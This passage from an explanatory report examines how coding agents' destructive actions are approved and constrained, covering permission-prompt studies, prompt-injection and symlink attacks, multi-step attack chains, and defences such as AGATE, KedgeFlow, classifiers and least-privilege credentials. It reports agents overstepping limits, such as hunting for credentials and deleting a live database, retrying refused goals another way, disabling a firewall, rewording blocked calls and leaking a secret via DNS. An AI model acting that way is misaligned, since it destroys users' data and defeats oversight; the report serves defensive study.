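The 60.7% figure counts each application equally, however many people use it, and assumes default settings, which users can change, so it doesn't measure the share of real deletions that go unapproved. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%, while including the toolkits instead raises it to 74.9%. The figures also cover only MCP calls, so they leave out requests like the one at PocketOS, which the agent sent with curl.

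The researchers calculated what would happen to the 25 applications if everyone adopted a different default:

| Default | Destructive tools: runs unapproved | Destructive tools: server refuses | Harmless tools: user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they found it | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
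| Every server fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few servers use it. Making every server fail closed would prevent all unapproved calls but would make most destructive tools unusable. Some servers would also refuse calls the user had just approved, because a server can't detect the host's prompt. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval, so that servers could refuse only when nobody had been asked.

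Prompting for every tool not marked safe would close most of the gap. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers label as safe. But users would also see a question for 82.6% of pairs involving a harmless tool (one that the search program flagged and the models then cleared), about two and a half times as many as now. These figures measure whether a person has to answer a question, not whether they read it.

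### How people answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported 93%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, meaning that people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Researchers had seen this with other computer warnings before coding agents existed.

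Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires requests known to be dangerous, and Anthropic reports a test that used them. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

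The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own production systems might do better. The decline over a session may also be partly due to differences between testers, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier. But the refusal rate was so low that manual approval would look unreliable even if these factors had lowered it considerably.

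People did better in a smaller experiment with clearer questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the rate was 32%.

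Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which is not a significant difference. A developer who reviews code carefully can therefore still approve commands without close review, and a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

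Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). This was still true after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The data are volunteers' own reports and can't establish causation. Perhaps people who approve quickly also see more go wrong.

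Users may be even less likely to notice a problem when the agent itself has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use an agent that an attacker had manipulated for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The study tested general trust in an agent rather than responses to permission prompts, but someone who trusts an agent's account of its work has little reason to doubt its requests.

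### Users who turn the questions off

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, and such programs can do nearly anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

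Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that "approval friction harms security" because frustrated users give the agent full access or write rules that are too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

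*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 review of 290 reports of agents harming people's files, found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command that didn't reveal its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. The review gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

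### Dialogs that don't match the action

Even a careful reader can't make a good decision if the dialog is wrong. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described a flaw in how six coding assistants handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. An attacker puts a link with a harmless name, such as `project_settings.json`, in a project. When the agent edits the link, it changes a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the list of keys that allow remote login.

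| Product | What the user saw | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit the harmless name | Anthropic rejected the report |
| Cursor | A request to edit the harmless name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request to edit the harmless name | Fixed |
| Amazon Q | An "Undo" button after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Acknowledged |
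| Augment | No question | Acknowledged |

Claude Code correctly identified the file behind the link in its reasoning, but the dialog didn't mention it. Anthropic replied that the case fell outside the threats it tries to defend against because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Holding the user responsible would be reasonable if the dialog had been accurate, but not when the user never saw the file's name.

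Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and neither company has explained the discrepancy. Wiz confirms that current versions warn users. Adversa AI reported a similar attack on products from six companies.

The flaw in Amazon's Kiro editor was worse, because the user's answer had no effect. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a developer who asks Kiro to read a web page and approves that request. The page contains hidden instructions to add a malicious MCP server to Kiro's settings, and the agent could make that change without permission. Kiro then loads the new settings and starts the server, which runs the attacker's program on the developer's computer. Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking the developer to approve the changed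 settings, but it loaded them whatever the answer. The attack worked within one or two attempts.

Fishbein attributes the flaw to one settings file that lacked the protection other files had. The researchers reported it in February 2026, and AWS told them in early April that it had fixed the problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) describes a different flaw in Kiro's command-line version. The permission prompt didn't check where its input came from, so text from another program could make Kiro run tools without the user's approval.

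An accurate dialog can also become misleading if the action changes after the user approves it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined how ten software frameworks handle approvals and found that an action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight frameworks where this could be tested. The paper compares this with European payment rules, under which a payment code is valid only for the amount and recipient that the payer saw.

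Tying an approval to an exact command still doesn't guarantee what the command will do. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested an approved `git commit` command, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. The project contained a script that ran before every commit and added all changed files. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit the user hadn't meant to save. There was no attacker, and the agent ran exactly the command the user had approved. Wang set up the project to produce this problem, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens in practice, but such scripts are common in software projects. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` went wrong in much the same way.

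### More questions or better ones

Yao and colleagues make a good case for more prompts. With no approval step, a person stops none of the destructive calls, while even inattentive testers stopped 13.6%. That is some benefit when a deletion can't be undone. Prompts also take little of a person's time if the agent seldom does anything destructive.

The companies that make coding agents mostly argue for asking users to approve fewer actions. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain Cursor's view that asking too often "creates its own safety problem". In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. These companies sell products that work faster with fewer interruptions, but Willison, who often criticizes their security claims, also accepts that constant confirmation won't make people behave safely.

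Extra prompts could even reduce the number of destructive calls that users stop. Suppose agents make 100 destructive calls, spread evenly over Yao and colleagues' pairs of tools and applications. Users would currently be asked about 35 of them. If they refused 17%, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session, they would stop about 6 calls. With a prompt for every tool not marked safe, users would be asked about roughly 94 calls. They would stop 16 if they stayed equally attentive, but only 5 if the extra prompts tired them and their refusal rate fell to 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine two unrelated studies and real calls are not spread evenly. On these assumptions, the extra prompts would help only if users kept refusing more than about 6% of dangerous requests.

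Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful, either. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the people who decided on all 18 actions. An 18-action day may be too short for fatigue to set in, so fewer prompts could still help in a long coding session.

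A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but 60% of the actions outside the task went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on everything. Most people in this group had chosen "ask" as their rule and then said yes when the assistant asked.

The content of a prompt may matter more than the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many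 plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

Kodathala and colleagues directly tested whether accurate information helps approvers, but they used language models instead of people. In one case, an agent meant to email a report to the user's boss also tried to send a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but all refused it when trusted software had written the description from the call itself. Across all the attacks, this change raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar. Nobody has shown that people would improve as much.

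Researchers have suggested other information that a prompt should contain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing what the next action would accomplish combined with earlier ones, which could expose a leak made up of harmless-looking steps. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user and are easy to check.

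At PocketOS, a prompt with this information would have shown that the volume held the live database, that the request would also delete its backups, and that Railway offered no way to undo it. Cursor could not have written that prompt alone, because only Railway had all the facts. Better prompts for cloud systems therefore depend on providers offering a reliable preview of what a request will do, as Terraform does with its plans.

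Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying to do the same thing another way. Trying another way is useful when the user objects only to the method, but dangerous when they object to the goal. A prompt could let the user say which one they object to, though the agent would still have to respect the answer.

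Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though it found that testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers each met their dangerous command without warning, among dozens of routine ones. The advice makes more sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the change affects production, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how well people do under those conditions.

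## Checking a chain of actions while it runs

Even a well-designed approval prompt usually shows one call at a time, so a reviewer can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose a company lets its agent read the customer table and email reports to outside partners. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they let the agent email the customer table to a stranger. The request to send the email may show only an attachment called `q3-report.csv`. The reviewer would have no reason to object unless they knew that the agent had filled that file from the customer table ten calls earlier.

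Harm can build up over a chain of actions without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked the agent OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent then changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the system, although each call seemed justified when it was made.

### The STAC experiments

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how often agents complete a harmful task when an attacker splits it into innocent-looking steps. In one example, a user asks the agent to compress an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, and finally clear out old archives. The last step destroys the only remaining copy.

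Language models generated 483 such cases, each with a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. The software ran each chain in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, to check that it worked. It then presented the earlier steps to the agent under test as a conversation that had already happened. An attacking model had up to three turns to persuade the agent to take the last step.

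The eight models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, rarely refused. They took the harmful step in 80% of cases on the first turn and in 91.2% by the third. The innocent-looking history explains only part of this. In 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the history and 72.8% of the time when the attacker just asked for the last step.

The attacker also had large advantages, because it was the agent's own user, knew all the tools and data in advance, and could invent the earlier conversation. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time when the agent used real file and browser tools and the attacker could not see the data in advance. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the attacks had worked, and no human checked its verdicts.

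Li and colleagues then tried adding safety instructions to GPT-4.1:

| Added instruction | Attacks that succeeded on the first turn | By the third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines learned from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

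Weighing harms and benefits worked best at first, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker could try again. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence did 7 to 10 percentage points worse. They argued with the defence, which seems to have made the agent suspicious.

Newer models remain vulnerable. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that attacks combining several tools succeeded more often than any other kind against every model tested, working 28% of the time against GPT-4o, 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% against Mistral Large 3. *CompoSkill* (2026) describes attacks that chain skills which have each passed a security scan. GPT-5.4 formed harmful chains less often than the other models tested, including Gemini 3.1. These studies used different attacks and left out the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how fast the problem is shrinking.

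Defences that use information from the whole session look more promising. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), ToolShield cut the average success rate of another set of multi-turn attacks from 84% to 55% across six models. DART, a defence that responds to how a session develops, cut it to 25%, with a small loss of usefulness. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes limits on what an agent's tools can do in combination, which sharply reduced attacks on five models while the agents still completed 96% to 100% of 26 harmless tasks.

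### AGATE: tracking where data and authority came from

A checker can catch the emailed customer table only if it can trace where the attachment's contents came from. AGATE, designed by Zhang and colleagues, runs inside the host and checks who authorised each call and where its data came from before the call reaches a tool. It applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model that an attacker could manipulate.

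AGATE has two sources of authority. The company can list permitted tools and limits in settings that the agent can't change, or a person can approve a call through the host. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text that the agent reads, such as a statement that the user has approved all future refunds, can't grant authority.

AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of short pieces of what the agent reads, along with their source. When a call would move material across a protected boundary, such as out to the internet, AGATE compares the call's contents with the fingerprints. It blocks the call if sending the matched data would break the company's rules about which data may go where. It also blocks forbidden tools and a few known dangerous commands. If a call only lacks approval, AGATE asks a person, or refuses the call when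 nobody is available. In the customer table example, the agent could email a summary, but AGATE should refuse an email containing rows copied from the table.

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 scenarios with made-up data on two hosts, for 252 runs in total. AGATE could block calls on one host, DeepSeek Harness, but only record them on the other, OpenCode. Twelve scenarios targeted business tools, such as those for refunds and messages. The agent made the targeted call in all 12 on OpenCode and in only 2 on DeepSeek Harness. This difference is weak evidence about AGATE because the instruction that carried the scenario's content to the agent never reached DeepSeek Harness in those rounds.

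In a later run, AGATE refused a call to the refund tool in a scenario where a forged note claimed standing approval. It failed in a scenario about permanently deleting mail. AGATE blocked one call because its contents matched something the agent had read, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and a later deletion call went through. The deletion was simulated, but the weakness is inherent in matching content. An agent that translated or paraphrased the customer table could probably send it out unnoticed. AGATE is designed to decode common formats that could disguise copied data, but the reported tests didn't cover this.

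AGATE also interfered with ordinary work, blocking at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocked calls, five involved legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two were blocked because of misleading filename matches, and one was blocked correctly under the rules. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

Relying on the model to resist attacks would be a poor substitute for such checks. Without AGATE, agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when it was fairly obvious from the text, and in 23 of 52 when it looked like routine work. The two sets used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. In other runs without AGATE, agents on both hosts copied a secret into a DNS record. Zhang and colleagues use this leak as their main example and explain how AGATE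 could block it, but they don't report a test in which it did.

### KedgeFlow: carrying out exactly what was approved

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, deal with the gap between what someone approves and what the agent then sends. Their main example is taking a server out of service, but the same procedure could handle a database change. Suppose an agent wants to remove the unused `fax` column from a production table whose structure is at version 41:

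1. The agent proposes the exact change, naming the database, the table, the column and the expected version. It has no credential for changing production.
2. A separate controller checks the proposal against the company's policy and any evidence the policy requires, such as a colleague's review. It then signs a grant, which permits this one change for a limited time.
3. The agent sends the request and the grant to a gateway, which checks the signature, the sender and every parameter. If the agent has switched to the `email` column or another database, the gateway refuses and the grant remains unused.
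4. The gateway marks the grant as used in a shared record before it contacts the database. If two copies of the request arrive together, only one can proceed.
5. The gateway obtains a credential for this database, checks that the policy still allows the change and sends the request.
6. The database makes the change only if the table is still at version 41. If a colleague has altered the table in the meantime, nothing happens.

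Suppose the database removes the column but its reply gets lost. Agents usually retry after an error, which could be harmful if the action were a payment or a deletion. KedgeFlow records the result as "Unknown" and leaves the grant used up, so the gateway refuses a second attempt even if the agent gives it a new request number. The gateway can query the database to find out what happened, but this doesn't repeat the change or restore the grant. Another attempt requires evidence that the first had no effect, and then a new approval. This is safer than retrying, but the work may stay blocked indefinitely if the database can't show whether the first attempt took effect.

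The version check in the last step ties the approval to the condition of the target as well as to the wording of the command. A similar check on the version of Terraform's state file could have stopped the command at DataTalks.Club after the agent replaced the file.

In He and Yu's tests, 32 simultaneous calls with the same grant produced only one change, and the gateway refused altered requests without using up their grants. But the tests used a scripted agent, a mock target and a single computer. They didn't cover a real database or a crash partway through a change.

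KedgeFlow also doesn't check whether a change is wise. When He and Yu deliberately set a lax policy, it carried out a harmful action exactly as approved. It doesn't detect approvals that are safe separately but harmful together, either. In He and Yu's example, a service has three servers and needs two. If two agents each have approval to remove a different server and both do so, the service is left one server short.

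### Models that decide which calls need a person

Several coding agents now let a classifier review calls in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick check passes most calls and a slower one reasons about the rest. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic's default rules tell the classifier to block an agent that searches for other credentials after a login error, as the agent at PocketOS did.

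A classifier can miss a dangerous call or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Recent measurements vary enormously:

| Product and test | Dangerous calls missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real sessions at Anthropic, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, planted dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
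| Codex, ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic. The planted commands are those that most human testers approved. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a chain of 500 calls would have about two false alarms, which a person could review. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, attack the classifier. Improvements made in response cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

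The November figures come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They used development and operations tasks that deliberately leave part of the user's intention unstated. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say to keep colleagues' files. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a classifier could at best have guessed some of those rules.

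When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the classifiers missed only 8% to 26% of the same 132 actions, and false alarms fell to 2% or 3%. Switching to a stronger model without adding the limits didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which counts as a block.

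Stating clear limits helped the agents even more. With the original requests, 91 of 384 task runs ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed such a change. But the researchers took these limits from the answer key, and a real user may forget one or get it wrong.

Anthropic's review of misses points to a similar problem. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Codex has a different fault. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because their effects seemed small or reversible.

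Better-written rules can reduce both kinds of error. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 models designed to give quick probabilities instead of text. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules cut one model's misses from 10.7% to 1.8%, and the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a product that uses such models. The test consisted of separate, invented tool calls, so it doesn't show whether the models would detect a harmful chain.

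A classifier that reads only a command can also be wrong about what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed and discards the changes if the model rejects them. With Caper, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper can't undo changes outside the copy, so it couldn't safely test a request to delete a cloud database.

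### What each check has to see

The three approaches depend on different information, so each would treat the emailed customer table differently:

| Approach | What it must see | What would happen to the email |
|---|---|---|
| AGATE | Everything the agent reads, and the contents of what it sends | Blocked if it contains copied rows, but probably not if the agent has rewritten them |
| KedgeFlow | The approved request, the sender and the current state of the target | Sent only as approved, so the approver must know what the attachment contains |
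| Classifier | The user's request and its limits, the earlier calls and enough detail about the target | Blocked if the classifier can work out what is attached and that the user didn't want it sent |

Anthropic hides the results of tool calls from its classifier because attackers can plant instructions in them. But a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is, and that information may appear only in an earlier result. Yang and colleagues tested several models that followed a common procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations when they couldn't see earlier results, and 4% when they could. The tests didn't include planted instructions, so they don't show how much of that improvement would remain under attack. AGATE can safely process hostile text because its rules don't act on instructions in the text, but the rules also can't take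 the text's meaning into account.

A company could combine the three. A classifier could choose which calls to send to a person, AGATE's records could show that person where the data came from, and a gateway like KedgeFlow's could carry out exactly what the person approved. Nobody has tested this combination, and each check would add false alarms and delays. It would also fail if the agent could send requests without going through a gateway, as the PocketOS agent did.

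## Limiting what one approval can reach

Limits set in the cloud account still apply when an approver, a classifier or a gateway fails to stop a dangerous request. If the agent's credential has no permission to delete databases, the provider refuses any request to delete one, even if a person approved it.

AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials permit, and to choose permissions by asking how much damage the agent could do outside its intended task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026, warning companies not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent's software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

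### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An agent that analyses storage costs needs permission to list files and read their sizes, but not to delete them. AWS gives the example of such an agent wrongly concluding that live data is unused, in which case a read-only role limits the result to a bad recommendation.

AWS customers can cap a role in several layers. A permission boundary is a maximum that a security team attaches to the role, and a session policy is a further limit on one temporary login. The agent gets only what every layer allows:

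permissions in effect = role ∩ boundary ∩ session policy

If the role allows reading, writing and deleting, the boundary allows reading and writing, and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. The boundary also limits later mistakes, because permissions added to the role by accident have no effect unless the boundary allows them too. Users of a ready-made coding agent usually can't add a session policy to each call, so they depend on the boundary and on choosing a narrow role in advance.

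AWS customers can also set different rules for a developer and the developer's agent. AWS labels requests that come through its own MCP servers, so a customer can write a rule that refuses deletions with that label but still lets the developer delete files by hand. But if the agent runs AWS's command-line tool in a shell, its request has no label and the deletion goes through. Removing the delete permission from the role blocks the agent's deletions in both cases, though the developer then needs a separate role for deleting files.

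BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, has one MCP tool that can change data and others that only read it. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) explains that a company has to use Google's access rules to block the tool that can change data. A check inside the agent's software can stop a misled model, but malicious code in the same software could ignore the check and use any credential the agent holds.

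Narrow roles take work to set up, because it is hard to predict every permission a task will need. AWS has a tool that drafts a role from logs of the permissions an agent has used. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against widening a role after every access error without checking whether the agent should have that access. Enough of these changes make the role too broad to limit the agent, so AWS recommends reviewing roles every quarter.

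Expiry dates protect against forgotten credentials. AWS recommends that agents' credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that credentials expire when the job is complete. If the token at PocketOS had expired before the agent found it, Railway would have refused the deletion. However, a short expiry time does little against a mistake in the current task, and it can interrupt a job that outlasts the credential.

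Some short-lived credentials are easy to renew. Railway's access tokens for outside applications expire after one hour, according to Railway's *Login and tokens*. But an application can request a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without another login, according to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*. An agent that can read both the refresh token and the application's own password could keep its access for much longer.

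### Separate accounts

A credential from one cloud account normally gives no access to another. If staging and production are in different accounts, an agent using a staging role gets an error when it tries to delete a production database. Separate accounts would prevent much of the damage from confusing a test system with a live one, a common cause of the accidental deletions. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents* goes further and puts the services that agents use in their own account.

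The main drawback of separate accounts is extra administration, since each needs its own network, logins and monitoring. The separation is also easy to undo by accident, for example by allowing a staging role to take on a production role or saving a production key on a computer where the agent works.

Suppose a small company that sells concert tickets has three accounts:

- Staging contains test versions of two databases, filled with invented data.
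- Production contains the live versions. The customer database has 50,000 records and the orders database has 20,000. Each belongs to a separate project.
- The backup account receives a copy of both live databases every night.

Each production project stores an upload key for the backup account. The key can add new copies but can't read, overwrite or delete existing ones. The company's owner is an administrator of all three accounts, and an account-wide token carries all of the owner's access, as Railway's account tokens do.

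The agent's reach depends on what it starts with:

| What the agent starts with | What else it finds | Live databases it can delete | Live records it can copy | Backups it can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token | Upload keys, which add nothing | Both | 70,000 | All |
| Project token for the live customer database | One upload key | One | 50,000 | None |
| Staging-only role | Nothing | None | 0 | None |
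| Staging-only role on a machine that stores a production key | The production key, then both upload keys | Both | 70,000 | None |

The agent with a staging-only role is more dangerous than the one with a project token, although its role looks narrower, because it can read a production key stored on the machine's disk. With that key, it can read the upload keys in the production settings. The upload keys don't give access to anything else, so the calculation stops there. If the company moved the production key to a machine the agent can't read, the agent could no longer reach any live data.

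Having three separate accounts did not limit what the account-wide token could reach, because one person's login covered all of them. The backups would have been protected if the backup account had a different login that the owner never used on a machine with an agent.

A company has to look for logged-in sessions as well as keys in files. The NCSC advises counting these sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. A command-line tool that a developer has left logged in to production would have the same effect as the stored key. The zero in the staging row also depends on the data there being invented. If the company had filled staging with real customer records, the agent could have copied them without reaching production.

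### Making deletions harder and reversible

Deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on after his loss, makes the provider refuse to delete a database until someone switches the setting off. The permission to switch it off should belong to a different role from the agent's. The setting protects only the database as a whole, so an agent that is logged in can still empty every table, as happened in the Opus 5 case. Deletion protection causes little inconvenience in production, but it interferes with work in staging, where automated tests may create and delete databases all day.

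Soft delete helps only if its grace period is longer than the company takes to notice the loss. Railway's grace period is 48 hours, so if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a company that notices on Monday morning is too late to restore it. A longer period costs more in storage and delays the erasure of personal data that a customer has asked the company to remove. Soft delete usually doesn't help if the agent overwrites the data, and an agent whose role lets it erase data immediately can bypass the grace period.

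Backups can cover both cases if they are outside the agent's reach and go back far enough. If an agent corrupts the orders database on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, the three most recent nightly copies contain the damage too, so the company has to keep older copies, which costs money. Some storage services can lock a copy until a chosen date, so that even an administrator can't delete it early. The lock protects the backup if someone steals an administrator's login, but it also stops the company from deleting a copy it made by mistake.

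A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable. A restore test like Grigorev's nightly one would reveal this, as well as how old the recovered data would be and how long recovery would take. For the ticket company, a deletion just before the nightly backup would lose almost 24 hours of orders even if the restore worked. The test also creates a new risk, because it needs a credential that can read the backups and produces another full copy of the customers' data. The agent should not be able to reach the credential or the copy.

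### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems in 2024 in an incident that didn't involve AI. The fund ran them in a private cloud, a group of servers that Google managed for it. Google's operators left a field blank in an internal tool when they were setting up the private cloud in early 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The blank field gave the private cloud a one-year term, and Google's systems automatically deleted the cloud when the term ended.

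Google says it would have notified UniSuper before any deletion that UniSuper had requested. Nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no warning. Railway's grace period had a similar gap, because it didn't cover deletion requests made through its API.

UniSuper had kept duplicates in two places. A joint statement with Google, published by UniSuper (2024), described these places as two geographies, while Google's later review describes them as two zones in a single region. Such duplicates protect against a fire or power failure at one site, but UniSuper lost both because they belonged to the private cloud that Google deleted.

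The outage began on 29 April, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). UniSuper had fully restored its services by 15 May, according to IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024). The backups saved the data, but members had more than two weeks of disruption while teams rebuilt hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

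The joint statement credited backups with another provider, and The Pragmatic Engineer concluded that without them UniSuper would have lost everything it stored at Google. But according to Google's review, published a week after that article first appeared, the deletion had not affected UniSuper's backups in Google's own storage service in the same region, and these were "instrumental" in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. Google has an interest in showing that its storage helped, but UniSuper's own page refers readers to the review for clarification.

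The backups with the other provider mattered, but they probably weren't the only copies that survived. The copies in Google's storage survived because they weren't part of the private cloud. A second provider also protects a company that loses access to its whole account. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took its service offline. Backups in a blocked account could be intact but unreachable. A second provider means another bill and more credentials to protect, which seems worth it for data a company couldn't operate without.

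### Keeping private data from leaving

A backup can replace a deleted database, but it can't recall a copy that a thief has taken. It even makes theft slightly easier, because the backup is another copy to steal. Controls that work well against deletion may therefore do nothing against exfiltration:

| Control | Against deletion | Against exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Prevents it | Doesn't stop the agent reading the data |
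| Deletion protection and soft delete | Block or reverse some deletions | No effect |
| Independent backups | Restore the data | No effect, and one more copy to protect |
| Outbound network limits | Help only if they block the provider's API | Block unapproved destinations |
| Caps on rows and call rates | Little effect, since one call can delete a database | Slow the copying |
| Automatic revocation | Too late for a single call | Can stop the copying partway |

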